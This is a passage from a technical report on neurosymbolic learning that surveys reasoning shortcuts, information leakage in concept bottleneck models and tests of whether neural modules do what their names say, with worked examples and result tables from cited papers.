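The simplest shortcuts are deterministic, meaning that α turns each combination of concepts into exactly one combination. In the car example, pedestrian and red light have four combinations, of which three mean "stop" and one means "go". The rules give the same output for all three stopping combinations, so α may turn each of them into any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible remappings. The "go" combination has to stay as it is. One of the 27 remappings is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

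In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the number of possible remappings by M to the power M. For a single network that takes two handwritten digits together as input, the ten pairs that sum to 9 would alone contribute a factor of ten billion.

Adding more images of the same combinations to the training set doesn't help. All 26 shortcuts in the car example fit a training set of any size, even if every combination occurs in it and every label is correct.

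### Two sums and eight mappings

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem as a puzzle with several possible solutions. In their first example, four neural outputs, n0 to n3, should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The rules supply only two facts:

```
n0 + n3 = 3
n1 + n2 = 3
```

If each output must stand for a different digit, eight mappings satisfy both:

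| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |

Suppose someone labels one output, showing that n1 is 1. Only the first and third rows have a 1 in the n1 column, so two mappings remain. The paper's main text gives four, but its appendix gives two for the same step. Four is correct if several outputs may stand for the same digit, because 16 mappings then fit at the start, and n1 = 1 leaves n0 free to be any of the four digits.

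A second label, n0 = 0, leaves only the intended mapping. No single label would have been enough, because a label has only four possible values and there are eight mappings to distinguish.

An obvious way to look for shortcuts is to take two concepts at a time and ask whether the network could have swapped them. Takemura and colleagues call a set of rules discriminative if swapping two labels in a valid mapping always breaks a rule. Any program without shortcuts must pass this test, because a successful swap would itself be a second valid mapping. But a program can pass and still have shortcuts. Their counterexample has three outputs, each of which must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2:

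```
n1 = n0 + 1  (mod 3)
n2 = n1 + 1  (mod 3)
```

The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2), but the two mappings that rotate all three labels, (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1), also satisfy both rules. Swapping any two labels in any of these three mappings breaks a rule, so a reviewer who checked only for swapped pairs would miss the alternatives and approve this program.

Rules that contain an "if" can also fail because a network can satisfy them by never meeting the condition. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, remove all the labels for the digit 6 from a training set and instead supply the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, but it then learns nothing about sixes.

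### What the network can represent

Whether a program has shortcuts depends on the network as well as the rules, as the second condition of the definition implies. A benchmark called MNIST-Half shows how much difference this can make. It uses handwritten digits from 0 to 4, but the training data contain only four kinds of sum:

```
0 + 0 = 0      0 + 1 = 1      2 + 3 = 5      2 + 4 = 6
```

The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. For the other digits, three sets of readings fit:

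| Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5, 4 + 2 = 6 |

Only the first row gives every digit a different reading. In the second, the network outputs 3 for both twos and fours, and in the third it outputs 1 for both ones and threes. MNIST-Half therefore has no shortcuts if we assume a one-to-one mapping, and two if we don't. We have no reason to assume one for an ordinary digit classifier, because nothing in its design stops it from giving images of two different digits the same output.

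Restrictions on the network can also remove shortcuts that the rules allow. Suppose a program reads one bit from each of two images and reports whether the bits differ (XOR). A network that looks at both images together can misread either equal pair of bits as the other, and likewise for unequal pairs, without changing the answer. Marconato and colleagues count 16 remappings that give correct answers, 15 of which are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

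The DeepProbLog addition program from the previous section also reads one image at a time, and it has no shortcuts if the training data include a pair of each digit. For example, two images of a 3 have the sum 6. A network that reads every 3 as the same digit must read it as 3, because no other digit added to itself makes 6. The same reasoning fixes every other digit. It doesn't work for XOR, because two zeros and two ones both give 0, or for MNIST-Half, because its training data contain no pairs of twos, threes or fours.

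### What good answers guarantee

That reasoning about pairs of identical digits underlies a positive theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, which Marconato and colleagues present in their overview. It applies to programs that use the same network on k separate inputs. If k copies of one concept always give a different answer from k copies of another, then low error on the answers guarantees low error on the concepts:

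```
concept error ≤ constant × (answer error)^(1/k)
```

The guarantee weakens as k grows. Ignoring the constant, an answer error of 1% allows a concept error of about 10% for two inputs and 32% for four. The exponent reflects the worst case, in which a misreading shows up in the answers only when the network misreads all k inputs in the same way. If one misreading has probability p, this happens with probability p to the power k. The amount of training data the theorem requires also rises quickly. For four inputs, halving the permitted concept error requires at least 16 times as many examples.

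Without such restrictions on the network, no guarantee of this kind is possible. Yang and colleagues measure how much the rules narrow down the concepts by counting the combinations of concepts that each answer excludes. In the car example, "go" excludes three of the four combinations, which is the maximum, while "stop" excludes only one, so the average over any training set that includes "stop" is below the maximum. They prove that whenever the average is below the maximum, a network can get every answer right while assigning the true concepts a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

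This theorem proves that such a network exists, not that training will find it. Marconato and colleagues list many studies in which ordinary training produced shortcuts on benchmarks, but they say it is hard to estimate how often this happens in real applications. A designer who knows only that the answers are accurate still can't bound how wrong the concepts are.

A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues makes it easier to check a particular program for shortcuts. Networks output probabilities, so there are infinitely many possible remappings, including blends of deterministic ones. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, however, if no deterministic shortcut exists, no blended one does either, so it is enough to count the deterministic ones, which are finite in number. If there are none, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have the intended concepts, although real networks rarely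 fit their data perfectly.

### The cost of checking

Takemura and colleagues prove that even the finite problem is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a program is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A second valid mapping proves that a program has a shortcut and is easy to check, but there is no known way to give a short proof for every program that has none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Choosing the smallest set of extra labels that would remove the shortcuts is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it.

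Worst cases may be rare, and the researchers' solver took less than 0.6 seconds on each of eight benchmark tasks. It stopped counting at 10,000:

| Task | Neural outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
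| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use scenes of simple objects, and the last two tasks are about driving. Arithmetic leaves few shortcuts because each sum or product excludes most combinations of digits. The driving rules exclude much less because many scenes require the same action.

The researchers then tried to remove the shortcuts by fixing one output at a time to its correct label. MNIST-Half needed one label. BDD-OIA needed 21 and Kandinsky needed eight, which was every output in both cases, so the rules did nothing to fix the meanings. These figures are probably too high, because for the four tasks without handwritten digits the solver had only two to eight synthetic examples, and a full training set would exclude more mappings.

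The same procedure never succeeded on SDD-OIA or CLE4EVR within 100 rounds, which is also hard to explain, because each round should fix one more output and 21 rounds should be enough for either task. The counts seem more reliable than the repair results.

### When the rules are learned too

So far the rules have been fixed and correct. But a program hypothesis is a guess about how the world works, so its rules may also be wrong, and a learner may adjust them along with the network. This can lead to what Bortolotti and colleagues call joint reasoning shortcuts, where the answers are right but the concepts, the rules or both are wrong.

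Some of these are harmless. Suppose the network in the XOR program reverses the first bit but not the second. If the rule is fixed, every answer will be wrong, but a learner that can change the rule can correct them all by replacing "the bits differ" with "the bits are the same". Anyone who notices that the first concept's values are swapped can then rename them and recover the intended program.

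Renaming can't repair every case. A network that sees both images could work out the answer itself and report it as the first concept, while always reporting 0 as the second. The learner could then settle on this rule:

```
answer = first_bit
```

This is another form of the empty program from the beginning of the report, with all the theory inside the network. As before, a preference for short visible text would favour it.

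The concepts can also be right while the rule is wrong. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a system has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every arrangement of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system with a joint shortcut returns −1, a meaningless answer, on the missing arrangement. A rule that subtracts the second digit's parity from the first's, with odd as 1 and even as 0, would give that answer and still be correct on all the training data.

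According to the overview, joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and the usual remedies work less well against them. A model trained with concept labels can learn accurate concepts without learning the correct rule. A counterpart of the theorem about deterministic shortcuts holds for joint shortcuts, so in many cases excluding the deterministic ones is enough to rule out the rest, but nobody knows whether any remedy is strong enough to exclude them.

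This part of the theory applies most directly to program hypotheses, though it doesn't fit them perfectly. It covers systems that learn their rules from data, many of which use a simple weighted sum of the concepts. A language model that writes a program has also learned from a great deal of human code, so it is much more likely to write addition than an odd subtraction of parities. This preference probably rules out many joint shortcuts in familiar subjects. It would help less with a theory that nobody has written down before, and no theorem quantifies how much it helps in either case.

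### Remedies

When the rules are fixed, the most direct remedy is to label the concepts. The number of labels needed depends on the network. If it processes each object separately, labels for one object carry over to every combination in which that object appears. A network that processes the whole scene at once could learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case someone would have to label every combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are more than two million combinations. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels removed the shortcuts in tasks with digits and simple shapes but not in BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models could supply labels with less human effort, though they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

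Choosing better training examples may take less work than labeling digits. The overview gives an example training set that contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. One shortcut that satisfies both sums reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first new sum fixes the reading of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and the 3 fixes 2. This requires no digit labels, but someone has to work out which sums to add.

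Another possibility is to train the same network on several tasks at once. If the program must also output whether the first digit is larger, the shortcut above fails, because it reads 3 and 2 as 1 and 4. Other shortcuts still work, such as reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues recommend multiplication as the second task and conclude that only the intended mapping then remains. But for these two training examples, the network could also read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 without changing their sum or product, and it could swap 3 and 2 in the same way. Addition, multiplication and the comparison together do leave only the intended mapping. Each additional task needs its own labels, and it may not be obvious which tasks would be enough.

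One can also add a reconstruction penalty, which discourages the network from giving two different things the same name by requiring that a second network can redraw the image from the reported concepts. This should remove both shortcuts in MNIST-Half, because a single output can't be redrawn as both a two and a four. It can't help with the eight mappings for n0 to n3, since each already gives every output a different digit. It is also impractical for street scenes, where the concepts leave out most of what is in the picture.

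Takemura and Inoue report that their method of connecting networks to logic greatly reduces shortcuts on variants of MNIST, including MNIST-Half, and they attribute this to giving each neural output its own logical statement. Their worked example suggests a simpler explanation. In it, the rule for a sum of 5 is satisfied only if the network classifies the first image as 2 and the second as 3. Under ordinary addition, the digits could also be 3 and 2, or 4 and 1, as in the two shortcuts. The rule therefore contains information about the digits that their sum does not, which alone would exclude both shortcuts.

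### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes need far fewer labels. A prototype is a typical example of a concept, and the network classifies a new image by comparing it with the prototypes. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) presents Soft-PNet, a system that uses one labelled image per concept and slightly altered copies of that image. Soft-PNet converts every image into a list of numbers and averages the copies' lists to get the prototype.

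When two digit images have a sum of 10, Soft-PNet starts with the digit pairs that fit, such as 1 and 9 or 2 and 8. It gives more weight to pairs whose prototypes are close to the images, then trains the network towards the weighted result. The rules narrow down the possible pairs, and the labelled images help to choose among them.

On MNIST-EvenOdd, where training includes only sums of two even or two odd digits, Soft-PNet classified 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the same possibilities without prototypes. On small sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. An older prototype method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia had similar concept accuracy, which suggests that the labelled images account for most of the gain. Soft-PNet's own contribution is that it needs no training objective designed for each task and takes up to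 half as long per pass through the data.

These are impressive results for ten labelled digits. But the theoretical guarantee for prototypes assumes that concepts fall into clear visual groups, as handwritten digits do. Pedestrians may not, since they can be close, distant or half hidden behind a van. Marconato and colleagues list prototypes among the methods that failed to remove all shortcuts in BDD-OIA.

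### Reporting the ambiguity

If shortcuts remain, a program can at least indicate which concepts they affect. BEARS, a 2024 method that shares several authors with the overview, trains a group of networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to find different groundings that all give correct answers. It then averages their outputs. The networks disagree about concepts that the rules and data don't fix, so the average is uncertain for those concepts and confident for the rest.

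In MNIST-Half, for example, a group that covered all three valid mappings equally would classify images of 0 and 1 with certainty. For an image of a 2, it would give the readings 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each. A reader could then tell which digits to distrust without any digit labels.

A single standard network often can't represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probabilities to each concept independently. For example, if the XOR program is given an image of 1 followed by an image of 0, the two readings that fit are (1, 0) and, under the shortcut, (0, 1). A network that gives each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1 also gives (1, 1) and (0, 0) a probability of 0.25 each, and both produce the wrong answer. A group of networks avoids the problem because each one can predict a single consistent reading. NeSyDM, a 2026 method, avoids it with one network that predicts the concepts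 step by step, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues summarise, NeSyDM matched or improved on BEARS in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

These methods don't correct any groundings, but they make labelling more efficient because people can label the most uncertain concepts first. If the networks disagree, at least one of them has the wrong grounding, but even networks that agree may all have learned the same shortcut.

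Programs that call pretrained models lie mostly outside this theory, because their networks learned from huge collections of images and text before anyone wrote the rules. Marconato and colleagues expect such training to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks at once, since matching millions of pictures to their captions should require a model to distinguish colours and shapes. They also cite work by Stein and colleagues on "symbol hallucinations". Language models prompted to produce both the concepts and a program for a task sometimes produced poorly grounded concepts and still reached high accuracy. No fixed set of rules causes these errors, so counting the mappings that fit the rules wouldn't reveal them. Finding them requires comparing the concepts a model outputs with what is actually in the input.

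## Information measures: what passes through the interface besides the label

Checking a network's concepts against the input can show that every concept is right and still miss some of the information the network passes to the program. If a network returns 0.73 for "striped" when shown a zebra, it counts as right because 0.73 is more than one half. But the program receives the number itself, which may also depend on things other than stripes. This extra information is called leakage, and unlike a reasoning shortcut, it can occur even when the concept has the right meaning.

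Leakage can occur even when the rule is fixed. Because the photograph in the braking program may show the obstacle, a network trained only on the final verdicts could learn to return 1,000 metres whenever the obstacle is too close and 0 otherwise. The comparison in the third line would then produce correct verdicts, but the network would have made the decision. Anyone who measured real braking distances would notice that 1,000 is wrong, but leakage is much harder to notice when the outputs look accurate.

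### What 0.73 can carry

Most measurements of leakage come from concept bottleneck models, in which a network predicts named concepts from an input and a label predictor works out the answer from the concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be wing colour and bill shape, and the answer would be the species. The label predictor is often just a weighted sum, so people can read it. They can also correct a concept the network got wrong and let the label predictor recalculate the answer, which researchers call an intervention. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a system has the same design when a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. The leakage measurements are therefore relevant to many programs that call pretrained models.

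Suppose a model has to identify four equally common animals and has only one concept:

| Animal | Striped? | Network's output for "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | 0.73 |
| Tiger | yes | 0.91 |
| Horse | no | 0.08 |
| Lion | no | 0.21 |

Every output is correct when rounded to yes or no. A label predictor that receives the rounded output can tell striped animals from plain ones, but can't tell a zebra from a tiger. If it receives the unrounded output instead, it can identify all four animals.

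This can happen even if training hasn't created anything like a code. If most photographs of zebras were taken from a distance, a well-calibrated detector would assign a lower probability to their stripes. But when developers train both parts together, they minimise a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error, and any extra information that helps to identify the animal reduces the label error.

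Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. A user who sees a value of 0.73 for "striped" on a zebra might change it to 1. That is closer to the usual value for a tiger, so the answer may change from right to wrong even though the zebra is striped.

### Two scores

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Identifying one of four equally common animals takes two bits. The network's number provides both bits, while the true concept provides only one of them.

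Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this difference into a score. C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's output, Y is the label, and H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the label:

```
concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))
```

The animal example scores (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

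Inter-concept leakage, the corresponding quantity for pairs of concepts, measures how much more information two predicted concepts carry about each other than the true concepts do. In the example, one striped animal has hooves and the other doesn't, so knowing that an animal is striped doesn't help predict whether it has hooves. But someone who sees the predicted value 0.73 can tell that the animal has hooves.

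Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, because outputs like 0.73 rarely repeat exactly and so can't be counted in a table. Their estimates varied little between repeated training runs and were close to zero for models trained to pass on only yes-or-no concepts. An older measure, which uses extra networks trained to predict one concept from another, varied widely and gave those models a substantial score.

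The scores also showed differences between models that accuracy did not. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, two models predicted both the concepts and the labels with perfect accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model kept its perfect label accuracy. The other, trained with a tenth of the weight on concept error, lost 67 percentage points because its label predictor depended on the exact values of the predicted concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

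### When a yes-or-no answer leaks

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure how much the network's outputs reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts.

```
leakage = I(Y;Ĉ | C)
```

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the network now returns only yes or no and fails to detect the stripes on tigers, so it returns yes for zebras and no for the other three animals. Its answer supplies 0.81 bits about the animal, less than the one bit from the true concept, so the score of Parisini and colleagues is zero. But if we know that an animal is striped and the network returns no, the animal must be a tiger, so the other measure gives a leakage of half a bit.

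This helps explain a disagreement in the literature. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model can't leak if its developers train the two parts separately and pass only yes-or-no values between them. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such values did leak, though less than probabilities. Separate training stops training from rewarding leaks, and rounding removes the decimals, but neither prevents a network's mistakes from depending on the label. A network can leak and still score zero if it loses as much information through errors as it adds.

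The conditional measure also covers all the concepts together. Averaging over single concepts can miss information found only in their combination, as when two outputs agree for one label and disagree for the other.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is, where log loss is an error measure that penalises confident mistakes. They tested this on artificial data with 30 levels of deliberate leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage did, but their stability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable, and a small neural network became erratic as noise increased. A few estimates were negative, although the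 true quantity can't be. The test shows that the measure can rank models, but not that its value in bits is accurate. A classifier can also miss information that is in a form it can't decode.

### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts, when the outputs could take many more values than the concepts they stood for, and when the list of concepts was incomplete. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

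Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the label depended on the concepts in a way that a weighted sum couldn't express. The network had done part of the label predictor's computation and encoded the result in the concept values. A short, readable rule can therefore make the rest of a program harder to read if the rule is too simple for the task and the network can adapt to it.

### A low score with the concepts bypassed

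Skirzyński and colleagues tested leakage on pictures of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. They wrote the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they knew which concepts mattered. One of these was whether the feet were pointy or flat. In one version of the task, they replaced this concept with six specific foot shapes, as if annotators had listed only what they saw in the training pictures. Four other shapes appeared only in the test pictures, on 40% of the robots.

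They calculated leakage scores for four kinds of model on this version, using a single training run. In a separate experiment, they gave each model its own answers back, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changes no concept, so any loss of accuracy means the model had been using something other than the concepts.

| Model | What its label predictor uses | Concept-task leakage | Change in accuracy with rounded answers |
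|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | one value per concept | 0.052 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | a learned list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | a list of uncertain numbers per concept | 0.108 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | the image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.002 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the label from the image. Its label predictor doesn't use the concept outputs, so training creates no pressure to put extra information in them. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model predicts the label from its concepts. Conversely, the standard model's concept outputs contain some extra information, but rounding them doesn't change its predictions.

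The figures for the two models in the middle need more caution. Parisini and colleagues avoid calculating the score from lists of numbers, because estimates of mutual information become more biased as the lists get longer. They also warn that a score based only on the concept probabilities is not very informative for these models, because their label predictors work from the lists. The rounding experiment is easier to interpret, but it removes legitimate uncertainty along with any leaked information, and it may give the label predictor values that were rare in training.

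Even so, rounding is an easy test for any hybrid program that passes probabilities or scores to its explicit code. It seems most useful when pretrained models supply the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models on concepts written by a language model and detected by CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones reduced the standard design's accuracy by 7.8 points, and so did replacing them with the model's own rounded predictions. On photographs of 25 bird species, a similar model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers corrected every concept. That result comes from one run, and some of the drop may have occurred because CLIP and the human annotators applied the concepts differently.

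### How much an interface can carry

A simpler approach is to ignore what the network does and count the different outputs the interface allows. The base-2 logarithm of that count is the interface's capacity, the most information, in bits, that one call can pass to the program.

| What the neural part returns | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One digit | about 3.3 bits |
| A probability rounded to two decimal places | about 6.7 bits |
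| 21 yes-or-no concepts | 21 bits |
| One 32-bit number | at most 32 bits |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 1,560 bits |

This follows from arithmetic, so it holds however the network behaves. The best guess for a digit can carry up to 3.3 bits, while the ten probabilities that DeepProbLog uses could carry up to 320 bits if each is a 32-bit number. Those probabilities let the program keep track of uncertainty, but they also leave far more room for leakage through the interface.

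A capacity is useful only when compared with the uncertainty about the answer. The sum of two random digits has about 4 bits of uncertainty, so a network that returns one digit can't determine the sum by itself. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes 7.6 bits, and a standard version of that task uses 112 yes-or-no concepts, which can encode the species many times over. Capacity also adds up over repeated calls, so a program that gets a yes-or-no answer for each of 1,000 video frames can receive 1,000 bits.

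The bound limits how long a message the network can send, but it doesn't measure how much each bit matters. If the program needs only a short message, the network can still determine the whole prediction. For example, the empty program `stops = model(...)` has the narrowest interface in the table, and its one bit is the whole prediction. Capacity also doesn't limit what the network takes in or how much it computes before answering.

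### Whether leakage is a fault

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training objective is at fault because it requires each output to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't exclude other information. An output could encode the entire image and still meet the objective. Corrections then have no clear meaning, because no single value corresponds to "striped". In practice, developers often substitute a value near the top or bottom of the range the network produced in training.

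Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls the outputs for all striped images towards one fixed value and those for all plain images towards another. If training succeeds completely, the output contains no information except whether the animal is striped, and setting the output by hand changes nothing else.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the harm with a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model encodes that information in the grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may erase it without knowing it was there.

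Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, starts from the same problem of missing concepts but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing for "benign" leakage. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. For leakage to be benign, the extra information must cover what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept must stay in a separate part of the output that a correction can change. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty for predicting the wrong label when every listed concept has its true value.

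He tested the idea on bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model with 500 additional unnamed outputs identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model designed to leak very little, and its concepts were almost as accurate. For each species, he listed the five outputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model did. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. He concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections if they are trained without the penalty.

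This is good evidence that leakage needn't make corrections useless. It is weaker evidence that the model remains interpretable, because 500 smaller weights can together outweigh the largest five. The gap in accuracy suggests how much the smaller weights matter. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the larger model was right and the other was wrong. The named concepts are unlikely to explain the difference, since both models predicted them about equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage would also explain only part of the answer, with lower accuracy. That is a reasonable case for using a model with leakage, but any measure of how much of a prediction stays opaque has to include the unnamed outputs, even if they are benign.

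Allowing only yes-or-no concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets, classifiers given the true values of the remaining concepts fell from almost 100% accuracy to between 66% and 84%. A better network could not recover that loss, because the classifiers already had the true values.

In the robot experiment, the loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from the missing concepts rather than from the narrow interface. With the incomplete list of foot shapes, the standard model classified 77.6% of robots correctly and the concept embedding model 85.8%. Perfect corrections narrowed the gap, raising accuracy to 85.7% and 87.6%. When the list instead included the general concept of pointy or flat feet, the standard model reached 92.0% after corrections, compared with 88% for an ordinary network working from the image. Adding the right concept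 improved accuracy more than leakage did, though in a real task someone would first have to discover which concept was missing.

Where nobody can, a program can put the extra information on its own line instead of carrying it inside "striped". A reader can then switch that line off, as with the learned correction added to the braking formula, to see how many predictions depend on it.

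## Controlled tests of whether modules do what their names say

The most direct test of a neural part is to have people work out what it should return and compare that with its actual output. An early test of this kind examined neural module networks, a 2016 design in which most steps of a program are small networks.

### A program made of networks

A neural module network has a parser, which turns a sentence or question into a program, and an executor, which runs the program on an image or a text. For example, "All the dogs are black" becomes

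```
equal(
    count(find[dogs]),
    count(filter[black](find[dogs]))
)
```

Here `find` should pick out every dog, `filter` should keep only the black ones, and `count` should count whatever it receives. If the two counts are equal, the sentence is true. An object detector first draws 36 boxes around things in the image, and `find` and `filter` each return a probability for every box. Training usually supplies only the final answer, so it doesn't require `find` to pick out dogs.

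*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured module faithfulness, the degree to which a module's output matches the operation in its name. The tests used NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs, and DROP, where it answers questions about a passage that call for counting, sorting or arithmetic. Experts drew the boxes that each step should return for 536 NLVR2 examples, and annotators marked the right words in the passage for 215 DROP questions. The researchers supplied the correct programs for these tests, so a parser's mistakes couldn't affect the faithfulness scores.

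The measure for images was the F1 score. Precision is the share of the module's boxes that match the annotators' boxes, and recall is the share of the annotators' boxes that the module found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is near zero if either one is. The detector sometimes produces no suitable box, so the highest score a module could reach was 0.89 rather than 1.

### How one module absorbs another's work

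The biggest influence on faithfulness turned out to be the design of `count`, even though `count` wasn't one of the modules scored. Subramanian and colleagues tried three versions:

- Layer-count uses the probabilities to combine the visual features of the boxes, then passes the result through a small network that outputs a number.
- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn.
- Graph-count has fewer than 300 learned parameters, which it uses to discount overlapping and low-confidence boxes. It has no access to the visual features.

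| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, words read in isolation | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Layer-count was almost as accurate as a network with no program, which scored 71.7%, but the steps of its program were close to meaningless. In one example, it returned the correct count of three even though `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

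The reason is that Layer-count has access to the image's visual features. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs, two of them black, and `find` wrongly returns only the black ones. Adding up the boxes would give two for both counts, and the program would wrongly answer that all the dogs are black. Training would then push `find` to include the third dog. A flexible `count` can learn to return three and two from the visual features, and once the answers are right, training won't correct `find`.

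Sum-count prevents this but counts inaccurately. If `filter` gives each of 20 boxes a probability of 5%, Sum-count adds these up to a count of one, even though the object probably isn't there. Graph-count recovered some of the lost accuracy without access to the features that let Layer-count take over other modules' work.

A module can also do the job of a later one. The modules receive each word from a language encoder as a list of numbers that reflects the rest of the sentence. In `filter[red](find[car])`, the list for "car" may already contain the information that the car is red. `find` can then return only red cars, which leaves `filter` with nothing to do. As with leakage, the declared interface doesn't show all the information that passes through it. When asked to find llamas, one model selected none, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating.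 A model that encoded the word without the rest of the sentence selected the llamas correctly.

The remaining improvement came from pretraining `find` and `filter` on another dataset, with labelled boxes for questions such as "Are there any red cars?". This raised the Graph-count model's faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing its accuracy. With all the changes, the model's accuracy was 2.5 points lower than Layer-count's.

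The size of the improvement depends on the averaging method. The figures above average F1 over examples. If every call to a module counts separately, the gap is much smaller, with Layer-count scoring 0.39 and the best model 0.55, against a ceiling of 0.92.

A module can score low without doing another module's job. Average faithfulness was 0.71 for `find[dogs]` but 0.05 for safety pins. Safety pins are rare in the data, so the module may not have learned to recognise them. The ceiling of 0.89 accounts for missing boxes but not for objects that are hard to recognise.

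*Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of programs that answer questions about images, describes another test, by Liu and colleagues, of a network that marks regions of an image. All its modules produced outputs in the same format, so the researchers could apply the final module after any step to see which region the network had selected. Most modules performed the function they were named for, but one had become a preprocessing step for the others. The review also notes that the usual remedies have drawbacks, since simpler modules can learn less and supervised ones need more annotation.

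### A module that answers by itself

On DROP, each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. The researchers scored it by how much probability it gave to each phrase it should have selected:

```
error = − sum over correct phrases of log(probability on that phrase)
```

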